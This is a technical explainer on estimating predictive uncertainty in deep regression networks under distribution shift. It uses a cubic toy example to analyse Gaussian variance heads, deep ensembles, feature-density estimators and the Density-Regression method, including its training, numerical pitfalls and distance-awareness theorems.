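# Scaling the predictive variance of deep regression networks by feature density under distribution shift

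## Why a predicted variance fails on unfamiliar inputs

Regression predicts a continuous quantity from an input, such as the temperature an hour from now or the depth at each pixel of a photograph. Deep neural networks do this well on inputs that resemble their training data. Many applications also require an estimate of how far off a prediction may be, so engineers often have the network output a variance with its prediction. On an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data, that variance can stay small while the error becomes very large. One remedy is to fit a probability density to the network's internal features and increase the predicted variance where the density is low.

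### The Gaussian head and its loss

A regression network has two parts. A feature extractor $f$ turns the input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$, the penultimate features, and a small regression head $g$ turns $z$ into the output, so that the whole model is $h(x) = g(f(x))$. In the plainest version $g$ returns one number and training minimises the squared error, which gives no measure of uncertainty at all. The usual extension goes back to Nix and Weigend in 1994. The head returns a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the model treats the target as a draw from a Gaussian with those parameters. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, keep the variance positive by passing the second output through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^s)$, and adding a small floor such as $10^{-6}$. Training then minimises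 the negative log-likelihood over the $N$ training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x_i) + \frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{2\sigma^2(x_i)}\right] + \text{constant}$$

Increasing the variance shrinks the second term and raises the first. For a single point with residual $r = y - \mu$, the derivative with respect to the variance is $(\sigma^2 - r^2)/(2\sigma^4)$, which is zero when $\sigma^2 = r^2$. Over many noisy targets at similar inputs, the best variance is therefore the mean squared residual in that neighbourhood, as desired.

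The loss depends only on predictions for inputs that occur in training. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) writes the expected loss as an integral over all inputs, weighted by $p(x)$, the density of inputs in the training distribution. Where $p(x)$ is zero, predictions add nothing to the loss. Two variance functions that agree on the training data but differ a thousandfold everywhere else therefore have the same loss, and training gives no gradient toward either one. The variance predicted away from the training data is a side effect of fitting the weights to that data.

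A network's predictions outside the training range depend on its architecture. A network of ReLU units, which output $\max(0, s)$, is piecewise linear, so it must eventually continue in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside that range had a coefficient of determination above 0.99 every time. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared activation functions on the target $x^2$, with training inputs between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, which saturate, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, grew linearly in both directions and reached about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the target is 40,000.

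The network computes the variance by applying softplus to an output from the same kind of layers as the mean. If that output slopes downward at the edge of the data, the variance falls to its floor farther out; if it slopes upward, the variance grows. The slope reflects a trend in the noise near the edge or the random initialisation, not distance from the data.

Two experiments show predicted variance failing away from the training data. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, fitted a mean and a variance network to a noisy sine-like curve on the interval from 0 to 10. Inside the interval, the mean was almost perfect, but the variance was too small. The variance did not increase outside the interval, where the mean was wrong. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, plotted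 the total predicted variance of a decoder that maps points in a plane to images of handwritten digits. The variance was reasonable near the training points, but it was smallest far from all of them.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, because Kang and colleagues had found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift toward a constant output as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best prediction that ignores the input. For a Gaussian head, that would be the mean and overall variance of the training targets, which is a fairly cautious prediction. However, nothing in the loss enforces this drift.

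Variance networks also have problems within the training data that need separate fixes. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes one that occurs when a large network fits every training point exactly, including the noise. The residuals go to zero, the derivative above reduces to $1/(2\sigma^2)$, and gradient descent drives the variance toward zero at an accelerating rate. Rescaling the variances on held-out data largely fixes this. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces another problem to the loss and reweights each point's contribution by a power of its predicted variance. Neither fix provides a training signal where there is no data.

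Jordahn and colleagues also explain why regression is more prone to this failure than classification. If a classifier's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its log-odds at distance $r$ from the decision boundary cannot exceed $Lr$, so smoothness alone limits its confidence near the boundary. A Gaussian regressor's variance is a separate function from its mean, so a smooth mean doesn't limit how small the variance can be.

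### A cubic continued past its data

A standard toy problem illustrates the failure numerically. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, drew 20 inputs uniformly between −4 and 4 and set $y = x^3 + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ has variance 9 (standard deviation 3). Suppose a network fits the curve perfectly up to $x = 4$, learns the right noise level, and then extrapolates along the tangent. The slope of $x^3$ at 4 is 48, so the network predicts $64 + 48(x-4)$ beyond that point.

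| $x$ | True mean | Prediction | Error | Error in predicted standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 125 | 112 | 13 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 216 | 160 | 56 | 18.7 |
| 7 | 343 | 208 | 135 | 45 |

The last column assumes that the predicted standard deviation stays at 3. At $x = 6$, the model puts nearly all its probability between 151 and 169, but the true value is 216. The standard deviation would have to be at least 28 for the true value to lie within two standard deviations of the prediction, which would make the variance about 87 times as large.

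The last linear piece of a trained network has to fit a stretch of the curve, so its slope will often be lower than the tangent's and its error larger. For example, a piece joining the true values at 3 and 4 has slope 37 and predicts 138 at $x = 6$, an error of 26 standard deviations.

### Noise, ignorance and ensembles

The noise estimate in this example is correct. The targets scatter around the cubic with a standard deviation of 3 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 6$. That scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, so more training examples would improve the estimate of it without reducing it. The missing 56 comes from epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge, and a few training points near $x = 6$ would remove most of it. The Gaussian loss trains the head to predict the aleatoric uncertainty.

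The usual way to add the second kind is a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train $M$ networks on the same full dataset, each from different random initial weights and with the data in a different order, and suggest $M = 5$ as a default. Each network $m$ returns its own mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's prediction is the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture:

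$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_m(x), \qquad \sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2$$

The first sum in the variance is the average noise estimate. The second measures how much the networks disagree, and it tends to be small where training data constrains them and larger where it doesn't. On the cubic, the five-network ensemble gave better uncertainty estimates than a single network, especially far from the training points. Miani describes a variance head's uncertainty as *predicted* by a function that may extrapolate badly, and the spread across different parameter settings as *deduced*.

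Disagreement is still an imperfect measure of error. If five networks all reach 64 at $x = 4$ and continue in straight lines with slopes of 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56, their means at $x = 6$ run from 144 to 176. The ensemble variance there is $9 + 128 = 137$, a standard deviation of 11.7. The error of 56 is now 4.8 standard deviations instead of 18.7, a large improvement, but the variance is still far too small because none of the networks bends upward with the cubic.

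An ensemble also has to store $M$ sets of weights and run $M$ forward passes for every prediction, which matters on a car or a phone, where memory and computation are limited. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that can flag unfamiliar inputs in a single pass. An early attempt by Detlefsen and colleagues summarises the training inputs by a set of representative points and moves the variance smoothly toward a preset value as the distance to the nearest point grows. In *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022) instead generate artificial inputs in sparse regions near the data and train the variance toward a prior there. In *Density-Regression*, Bui and Liu (2024) use one network and divide its variance by the density of the features, so the extra computation at test time is one density evaluation.

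### Three ways to estimate a density

Fitting a density to raw images is hard. The penultimate features form a shorter vector, already organised around the task, and a fairly simple model can often describe them. The feature density $p(z)$ is fitted to the features $z_i = f(x_i)$ of the $n$ training inputs.

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every training feature and averages them. With Gaussian bumps of width $b$,

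$$p(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{N}(z;\, z_i,\, b^2 I)$$

A vector far from every $z_i$ gets a value near zero. The estimate depends strongly on $b$. If $b$ is too small, the estimate is a set of isolated spikes, and if $b$ is too large, it fills in real gaps. The method also has to store all $n$ feature vectors and, in its direct form, compare each new input with all of them.

A Gaussian mixture model replaces the $n$ bumps with $K$ larger ones, each with its own weight $\pi_k$, centre $m_k$ and covariance matrix $S_k$:

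$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, m_k,\, S_k), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k = 1$$

This is compact and quick to evaluate. It works well if the features form a few rounded clusters, but less well if they lie along a thin curved sheet.

A normalizing flow can follow more complicated shapes. It learns an invertible map $t = s(z)$ that carries the features to a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and computes the density through the change-of-variables formula:

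$$\log p(z) = \log p(t) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial t}{\partial z}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. In one dimension, suppose the map is $t = (z-10)/2$. At $z = 10$, $t = 0$, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.399. The derivative of the map is ½, so $p(z) = 0.199$, the correct peak for a Gaussian centred at 10 with standard deviation 2. Training fits the map to maximise the total log-density of the training features. A flow is itself a neural network, so its behaviour far from its own training data is also open to question.

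### What can shift

"Distribution shift" covers several kinds of change, and a density over features does not detect all of them. Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while the relation between input and target, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The cubic tested at $x = 6$ is an example, and a density fitted on inputs between −4 and 4 should be low there.

The relation between inputs and targets can also change. Suppose the targets started to follow $x^3 + 50$ while the inputs stayed between −4 and 4. Every prediction would be off by 50. The feature density depends only on $x$, so it would not change, and no method based only on input density could detect the error.

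A change in the range of targets is harder to classify. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) includes several such cases. In one, a network learns to count cells in synthetic microscope images that contain 50 to 150 of them, and the test images contain 1 to 200. In another, the training images exclude counts between 50 and 150, so the unfamiliar region is in the middle of the range. In a medical example, the network learns to predict the volume of the heart's left ventricle at the end of a contraction and is tested on the larger volume just before one. Images with larger targets usually look different, so the inputs shift along with the targets. Whether the feature density drops depends on whether the features reflect that difference.

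The problem is also common beyond toy curves. All ten methods they tested, including ensembles, were well calibrated without a shift but became highly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

### Measuring whether the uncertainty is right

The simplest check is coverage, the share of true targets that fall inside a prediction interval. A 90% interval should contain about 90% of them. For a Gaussian prediction, that interval is $\mu \pm 1.645\,\sigma$.

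Calibration error tests many probability levels at once. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function the model predicts for test input $i$, so that $F_i(y_i)$ is the probability it gave to values at or below the true target. For levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$, Bui and Liu compute

$$\text{cal} = \sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(p_j - \frac{|\{i : F_i(y_i)\le p_j\}|}{n}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is now the number of test points. If the model is right, 30% of targets fall at or below its 30% quantiles, 80% at or below its 80% quantiles, and every term is close to zero. The score is a sum, so it grows with the number of levels, and two values are comparable only if they use the same ones.

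Neither measure is enough alone. Take a forecaster for the cubic problem who never looks at $x$ and always gives the overall distribution of $y$. On new data from the training range the calibration is perfect, since targets follow that distribution by definition. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{4^6/7 + 9}$, or about 24.4, when a model that uses $x$ needs only 3. Sharpness picks up the difference:

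$$\text{sha} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{var}(F_i)}$$

Here a smaller value means tighter predictions, and the lazy forecaster scores about eight times worse.

Averaging over a test set can also hide a failure on unfamiliar inputs. If 90% intervals cover every target on the familiar half of the set and 80% on the unfamiliar half, overall coverage is exactly 90%. Researchers therefore commonly report scores for shifted data separately. On such data, a larger sharpness value may even be better, because a model should give wider predictions when its errors grow.

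## Density-Regression: dividing the variance by the feature density

Density-Regression (Bui and Liu, AISTATS 2024) takes the variance that a Gaussian head predicts and divides it by the feature density $p(z)$. The idea came from *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023), which multiplies a classifier's output scores by the same kind of density.

### From an exponential family to a Gaussian

An exponential family is a set of distributions whose density is the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed functions of the outcome, divided by whatever makes the total probability 1. The Gaussian is one, with $y^2$ and $y$ as the functions. Bui and Liu let the network choose the weights. If $q(z,y)$ is the weighted sum, the predictive distribution without a density is

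$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-q(z,y))}{\int \exp(-q(z,y'))\,dy'}$$

Density-Regression multiplies the exponent by the feature density:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-p(z)\,q(z,y))}{\int \exp(-p(z)\,q(z,y'))\,dy'}$$

Dividing the variance by $p(z)$ is the same as raising the original distribution to the power $p(z)$ and normalising again. For example, if $p(z) = 1/4$, a value of $y$ that was half as likely as the most likely value becomes $0.5^{1/4} \approx 0.84$ times as likely as the most likely value. Powers below 1 flatten the distribution and powers above 1 sharpen it, but the most likely value stays the same for any positive power.

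To obtain a Gaussian, Bui and Liu use the functions $zy^2$, $y^2$, $2zy$, $2y$, $z$ and 1, each with its own weight. Grouping them by powers of $y$ gives

$$q(z,y) = a(z)\,y^2 + 2b(z)\,y + c(z)$$

where a final linear layer can compute $a(z)$ and $b(z)$ from the features. Completing the square turns the exponent into

$$-p(z)\,q(z,y) = -p(z)\,a(z)\left(y + \frac{b(z)}{a(z)}\right)^2 + p(z)\left(\frac{b(z)^2}{a(z)} - c(z)\right)$$

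The last term does not contain $y$, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains has the form of a Gaussian exponent, $-(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Matching the two gives Bui and Liu's Theorem 3.1:

$$\mu(x) = -\frac{b(z)}{a(z)}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,a(z)}$$

The result holds only where $a(z)$ is positive. If it is negative, the exponent grows with $y^2$ and the integral is infinite.

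### Keeping the variance positive

A linear layer can return negative numbers, so training with these formulas could fail at any step. Corollary 3.2 avoids this by having the layer output the logarithm of $a(z)$. The head now has two linear outputs, $s(z)$ and $m(z)$, where $s$ is no longer the flow's map from the previous section. Bui and Liu write

$$\sigma^2(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log 2 + \log p(z) + s(z)\right]\right)^2, \qquad \mu(x) = \sigma^2(x)\,\big(-2\,p(z)\,m(z)\big)$$

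which simplifies to

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{2\,p(z)\,e^{s(z)}}, \qquad \mu(x) = -\frac{m(z)}{e^{s(z)}}$$

This is a slightly different model from the one in the theorem, although they call it a rewriting. For a fixed density, the inverse variance is now exponential in the features instead of linear.

The formula for the mean multiplies by $p(z)$ once and divides by it once, through $\sigma^2$, so the density cancels. For fixed weights, the density therefore changes only the width of the prediction and cannot correct a wrong mean. By contrast, *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) uses a density ratio in a Gaussian predictor that relies more on a preset base distribution, including its mean, as the shift grows.

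The mean does depend on $s(z)$, however. An ordinary Gaussian head computes its mean with a separate linear output, so beyond the data the mean of a ReLU network continues in a straight line. In Density-Regression this happens only if $s(z)$ is constant there. Otherwise, the mean is a linear function times an exponential one and can shrink toward zero or grow very quickly.

Taking logarithms of the variance shows how strongly the density acts:

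$$\log \sigma^2(x) = -\log 2 - s(z) - \log p(z)$$

The log-variance rises by one unit for each unit the log-density falls. This coefficient is fixed, so training cannot adjust how strongly the density affects the variance.

### The cubic with a density

In the cubic example, the prediction of 160 at $x = 6$ is 56 too low, and the predicted standard deviation is only 3. Suppose $s(z)$ stays constant beyond the data and the density is 1 at the edge, $x = 4$. A variance of 9 then requires $e^{s} = 1/18$, and a mean of 160 requires $m = -160/18$, or about −8.9.

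For that error to be within two standard deviations, the variance must be about 87 times as large, so the density must fall about 87-fold, which lowers its logarithm by 4.5. The mean is still $8.9 \times 18 = 160$.

How the width changes at other inputs depends on the shape of the density's tail. For this toy problem, Bui and Liu use a kernel density estimate with an exponential kernel, which decays as $e^{-d/b}$ with distance $d$. Suppose that $x$ is the only feature. The table compares an exponential tail with a Gaussian one, which decays as $e^{-kd^2}$ from the edge. Both fall 87-fold between $x = 4$ and $x = 6$.

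| $x$ | Error of the mean | Standard deviation needed | Fall in density needed | Standard deviation, exponential tail | Standard deviation, Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 6.5 | 4.7-fold | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 56 | 28 | 87-fold | 28 | 28 |
| 7 | 135 | 67.5 | 506-fold | 86 | 457 |

With the exponential tail, all three errors fall within two standard deviations. The Gaussian tail gives an interval that is too narrow at 5 and nearly seven times wider than necessary at 7. A good match between the width and the error is partly luck, because the density model contains no information about the cubic.

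The required fall in density also depends on the noise. If the targets scattered with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 3, the error at $x = 6$ would still be 56, but the predicted standard deviation would have to grow 93-fold and the density would have to fall about 8,700-fold. The actual density is the same in both cases because the inputs are the same. Density-Regression multiplies the noise estimate, so when the noise is small, a moderate factor still gives a small variance. A deep ensemble instead adds a separate term for the disagreement between its members.

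### Training in three steps

Training starts by fitting an ordinary Gaussian regressor. This step leaves $p(z)$ out of both formulas and trains the extractor $f$ and the head together by minimising the negative log-likelihood. In Bui and Liu's demonstration code, the extractor has two layers of 100 ReLU units, so $z$ has 100 components, and the head is a single linear layer with two outputs.

The second step freezes the extractor and fits the density to the training features by maximum likelihood, without using the targets. The extractor is frozen because the density would no longer match the features if they changed. Training both together on this objective would also fail, because the extractor could raise the log-density without limit by shrinking all the features toward a single point. For example, halving every component of a 100-dimensional feature vector raises the density by a factor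 of $2^{100}$.

Any density model can go here. Outside the toy problem, Bui and Liu use the normalizing flow from Density-Softmax, which they build from coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the feature vector into two parts, $z_a$ and $z_b$, keeps the first, and scales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

$$t_a = z_a, \qquad t_b = z_b \odot e^{S(z_a)} + T(z_a)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. Inverting the layer means reading off $z_a$, recomputing $S$ and $T$, and undoing the shift and the scaling. The log-determinant in the change-of-variables formula is the sum of the components of $S(z_a)$, so it takes almost no compute. $S$ and $T$ are networks of five layers with 16 units each.

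The third step keeps the extractor and the density fixed and retrains the head with $p(z)$ in the formulas, using the same negative log-likelihood loss. The code passes in features and log-densities directly, so this step trains only one linear layer.

### What refitting the head can offset

The refit is necessary because the absolute value of a density means little. It depends on the scale of the features, as the factor of $2^{100}$ shows, and without a correction the predicted variance would inherit that arbitrary factor. To see what the head can correct, split the log-density into a constant, a part that is linear in the features, and a remainder:

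$$\log p(z) = c + v^\top z + r(z)$$

Since $s(z)$ is a linear function of $z$ plus a constant, the refit can subtract $c + v^\top z$ from it. The first two parts then disappear from the variance, and only $r(z)$ still affects the width.

The head can remove the constant without changing the mean by lowering $s$ by $c$ and multiplying $m$ by $e^{-c}$. Removing the linear part is harder, because preserving the mean would require multiplying $m(z)$ by $e^{-v^\top z}$, and the result is no longer linear. The refit therefore has to balance a better variance against a worse mean. The density can thus change the mean through this last round of training, even though it cancels from the mean when the weights are fixed.

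The refit gets the overall width right on the training data. The head can scale every variance by the same factor without changing the mean, and the loss is lowest when the squared residuals, each divided by its predicted variance, average exactly 1. The width can still be wrong in particular regions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. Half of the training inputs lie in a dense middle region and a quarter lie on each side, where the density is a quarter as high. A linear function cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle, so the refit can only adjust the constant. The predicted standard deviation becomes 2.4 in the middle and 4.7 at the sides, which satisfies the condition on the average but is too small in the middle and too large at the sides.

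Because $s(z)$ is linear everywhere, a correction learned on the training data also continues beyond it, where no training points constrain it. In the table's exponential tail, the log-density falls by about 2.2 per unit of $x$ beyond the edge. If it also falls by 0.5 per unit across the training range, the refit can tilt $s$ to cancel that trend, and the tilt still cancels 0.5 per unit outside the range. With the mean unchanged, the standard deviation at $x = 6$ is then 17 instead of 28, and the error is 3.3 standard deviations instead of 2. On the other side of the data, the same tilt makes the predictions wider.

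When there are many features, the remainder $r(z)$ can be large even for ordinary inputs. If $z$ is made up of 100 independent standard Gaussian variables, then $\log p(z)$ is a constant minus $\|z\|^2/2$, which has no linear part. The standard deviation of this log-density across inputs from the training distribution is $\sqrt{100/2}$, or about 7.1. Two familiar inputs whose log-densities differ by this much would get variances that differ by a factor of about 1,200, far more than the 87-fold change needed for an unfamiliar input in the cubic example. With 10 independent variables instead of 100, the factor is about 9.

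Trained features are usually correlated, so the effective number of directions can be much smaller than the length of the vector. Bui and Liu report average widths on familiar data close to those of a plain Gaussian network, so the log-densities in their experiments must have varied much less than in the 100-dimensional case. But the formula doesn't prevent the problem, so anyone applying it to a new network should check how much $\log p(z)$ varies on held-out familiar data.

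### Prediction and a numerical trap

At test time, the network computes $z$ in one forward pass, the density model returns $\log p(z)$, and the two formulas give the mean and variance.

The published code computes the mean in the unsimplified form, multiplying the variance by $-2\,p(z)\,m(z)$, which requires exponentiating the log-density. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent positive values below about $e^{-103}$ or above about $e^{88}$. If $\log p(z) = -110$ for a very unfamiliar input and the head has the weights of the cubic example, the density rounds to zero, the variance overflows to infinity, and their product is undefined. The program then returns no valid mean, although the correct answer is still 160.

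Such values need not be rare. For 100 independent standard Gaussian features, the log-density at a typical training input is about −142. Computing the mean as $-m(z)\,e^{-s(z)}$ and keeping the variance as a logarithm removes the undefined product. The refit would still have to absorb the large constant into $s$ and $m$, so it also helps to subtract the average training log-density from every $\log p(z)$ before the refit. This only changes $c$, so the head can still represent the same set of predictions. Bui and Liu's training algorithm for Density-Softmax includes such a step, but their algorithm for regression does not.

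### Density-Softmax, the version for classification

A classifier's head returns one score, or logit, per class. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. Density-Softmax multiplies all the scores by $p(z)$ first:

$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(p(z)\,g_i(z))}{\sum_{j}\exp(p(z)\,g_j(z))}$$

For two classes with scores 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 98% at a density of 1 and 60% at a density of 0.1, and this probability approaches 50% as the density approaches zero. The order of the scores never changes, so for fixed weights the predicted class stays the same, as does the mean in regression. A classifier's uncertainty can't exceed that of a uniform distribution over the classes, but a Gaussian's variance has no upper limit. An error of a few orders of magnitude in a very small density therefore makes almost no difference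 to the classifier, while in regression it changes the variance by as many orders of magnitude.

Bui and Liu divide every density by the largest one in the training set, so that values on the training data lie between 0 and 1. They argue that Density-Softmax cannot worsen the calibration of a classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level, because a factor below 1 lowers confidence and does not change accuracy. This does not follow, because the factor can lower confidence too far. If a group of predictions is 90% accurate with an average confidence of 95%, reducing the confidence to 60% widens the gap from 5 points to 30.

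The training has the same three steps, with one addition. While the extractor learns, the loss includes a penalty

$$\lambda\left(\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2 - 1\right)^2$$

where the norm measures how far the features can move per unit of change in the input, in the most sensitive direction. The penalty pushes the extractor toward being 1-Lipschitz, which means that two features are never farther apart than the inputs they came from. A slightly corrupted image should then land near the original in feature space. The constraint does not work in the other direction, so two very different images may still have nearly the same features.

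The penalty acts only at training inputs, so it does not guarantee the constraint elsewhere. Bui and Liu's calculated upper bound on how much their extractor could stretch distances was about 4.5 million without the penalty and 2.8 million with it. Such bounds can be far above the true value, so these results neither confirm nor rule out a constant of 1.

The penalty clearly affected accuracy and calibration. Bui and Liu trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on clean and artificially corrupted images. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, a different measure from the one used for regression.

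| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 0.015 | 77.0% | 0.086 |
| 0.0001 | 96.0% | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.060 |
| 1 | 95.0% | 0.015 | 80.0% | 0.039 |
| 1, without refitting the head | 94.8% | 0.017 | 79.9% | 0.041 |

An ordinary classifier had a calibration error of 0.153 on the corrupted images, and a deep ensemble had 0.087. Even without the penalty, the density and the refit thus made a single network as well calibrated as the ensemble. Refitting the head made little difference in classification, where the rescaling had already removed the arbitrary factor from the density.

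Density-Regression omits the penalty. Its first step minimises only the negative log-likelihood, so nothing in its training explicitly controls how the extractor maps distances between inputs to distances between features.

### Size and speed

Bui and Liu (2024) report that Density-Regression is about a quarter of the size of a deep ensemble and makes predictions five times faster on three types of graphics processor. These ratios are more informative than the absolute values in their charts. The axis for prediction time reaches 25,000 milliseconds (25 seconds) per sample, which is implausibly long for networks this small, since the axis for model size ends at 20,000 weights.

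The Density-Softmax experiments give exact figures for larger networks with the same kind of flow. Bui and Liu ran two standard image classifiers, Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet. The times are for a single RTX A5000 graphics processor.

| Model | Parameters, Wide ResNet-28-10 | Time per sample | Parameters, ResNet-50 | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
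| Single network | 36.50 million | 518 ms | 25.61 million | 300 ms |
| Density-Softmax | 36.58 million | 521 ms | 25.88 million | 300 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 145.99 million | 1,520 ms | 102.44 million | 701 ms |

The flow adds about 0.2% to the first network's parameters and 1% to those of the second, whose feature vector has 2,048 components instead of 640. The ensembles have four times as many parameters as a single network but take only 2.3 to 2.9 times as long, so the saving in memory is larger than the saving in time.

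Training takes longer than for a single network because it has three steps instead of one. In Density-Softmax, the gradient penalty adds time and memory, although the total was still less than training an ensemble required. Fitting the density and refitting the head don't require gradients through the extractor, so engineers can also add both steps to an already trained network.

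## Does low density mean far from the training data?

Dividing the variance by the feature density only helps if the density is low where the network has little training data. Bui and Liu support the method with two theorems about distance in the feature space. The numerical cases used here to check those theorems are illustrative and don't come from their experiments.

### The two theorems

Bui and Liu measure how far a feature vector $z$ is from the training data by its average distance to the training features:

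$$d(z) = \mathbb{E}\,\|z - Z\|$$

where $Z$ is a random draw from those features. They call a model distance-aware on the feature space if some measure of its uncertainty, such as the predictive variance or the entropy, is a monotonic function of $d(z)$. Two feature vectors with the same average distance must therefore get the same uncertainty, and the one with the larger distance must get more.

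Theorem 3.5 covers the two extremes. As $d(z)$ goes to infinity, the density goes to zero and the variance to infinity. As $d(z)$ goes to zero, the density goes to infinity and the variance to zero, so the model becomes certain of a single value. According to Theorem 3.6, Density-Regression is also distance-aware between these extremes.

To prove Theorem 3.6, Bui and Liu start from the entropy of a Gaussian prediction, $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{1}{2}$, which rises with the variance. If the output of the regression head stays fixed, the entropy falls as the density rises. They then show that the density falls as the average distance $d(z)$ rises, but only for a single Gaussian in one dimension. The claim is correct in that case because both depend only on how far $z$ is from the centre. A normalizing flow maps the features to a Gaussian variable, but the density of the features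 also includes the Jacobian determinant of the map and need not be Gaussian.

### Far from the data

The limit at infinity relies on a lemma by Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*. They prove that the density tends to zero far away if it is a Gaussian mixture or a radial flow. In a mixture, every component tends to zero. A radial flow moves points toward or away from a centre $z_0$:

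$$g(z) = z + \frac{\beta\,(z - z_0)}{\alpha + \|z - z_0\|}$$

No point moves by more than $|\beta|$, so a distant point stays distant, and the Gaussian density at its new position is close to zero. The determinant tends to 1 as distance grows, so it cannot offset the low Gaussian density.

The lemma covers neither the kernel density estimate in Bui and Liu's toy experiment nor the coupling flow in their other experiments, but its conclusion still holds for both. Each bump in the kernel estimate tends to zero, as the components of a mixture do. A coupling layer is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so its output goes to infinity whenever its input does. The layer multiplies some features by $e^{S}$, and Bui and Liu end the network $S$ with a tanh function, which keeps each component between −1 and 1. The Jacobian determinant of a layer that scales $k$ features is therefore at most $e^k$,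 so the Gaussian density multiplied by these determinants still falls to zero.

However, the bound is very loose. If a layer scales 320 of the 640 features of a Wide ResNet, its determinant can be as large as $e^{320}$. In the Gaussian coordinates, a typical training vector has length $\sqrt{640}$, or about 25. With the largest possible determinant, a vector of length 36 has the same density as a typical vector whose determinant is 1. Additional layers loosen the bound further. The limit at infinity therefore provides little assurance about moderately unfamiliar inputs.

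Charpentier and colleagues also prove a version for inputs instead of features. If an input $x$ is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, a ReLU extractor eventually acts as a single linear map, so the features move away along a straight line. The density along that line tends to zero for almost every $x$, provided that the rows of the linear map are independent and the density has bounded derivatives. The condition on the derivatives excludes, for example, a density with spikes of equal height at 1, 2, 3 and so on, each half as wide as the one before, which has a finite total area but does not tend to zero. The theorem has limited relevance to photographs, since pixel values have a maximum and an unfamiliar scene is not a familiar one multiplied by a large number.

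A density that tends to zero is also not enough to make the variance grow. The log-variance is a constant minus $s(z)$ minus $\log p(z)$, where $s(z)$, the head's output, is linear in the features and can grow enough to offset the fall in density. Bui and Liu hold $s(z)$ fixed in their proof. The log-density of a Gaussian mixture or a radial flow falls quadratically far from the data, so it eventually outweighs any linear function. The same is true of the coupling flow, because its scaling is bounded and its shift, a ReLU network, grows at most linearly. The variance therefore does go to infinity for the densities in their main experiments.

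The exponential kernel in the toy experiment is different, because its logarithm falls only linearly. Take a single feature with $p(z)$ proportional to $e^{-|z|}$ and a head with $s(z) = 1.5z$. Then

$$\log\sigma^2 = \text{constant} + |z| - 1.5z$$

For positive $z$, the log-variance falls by 0.5 per unit, so the prediction becomes more confident as the feature moves farther from the data. The table compares this with the result for a standard Gaussian density and the same head.

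| $z$ | Standard deviation relative to $z = 0$, exponential tail | Standard deviation relative to $z = 0$, Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 148 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 40 million |

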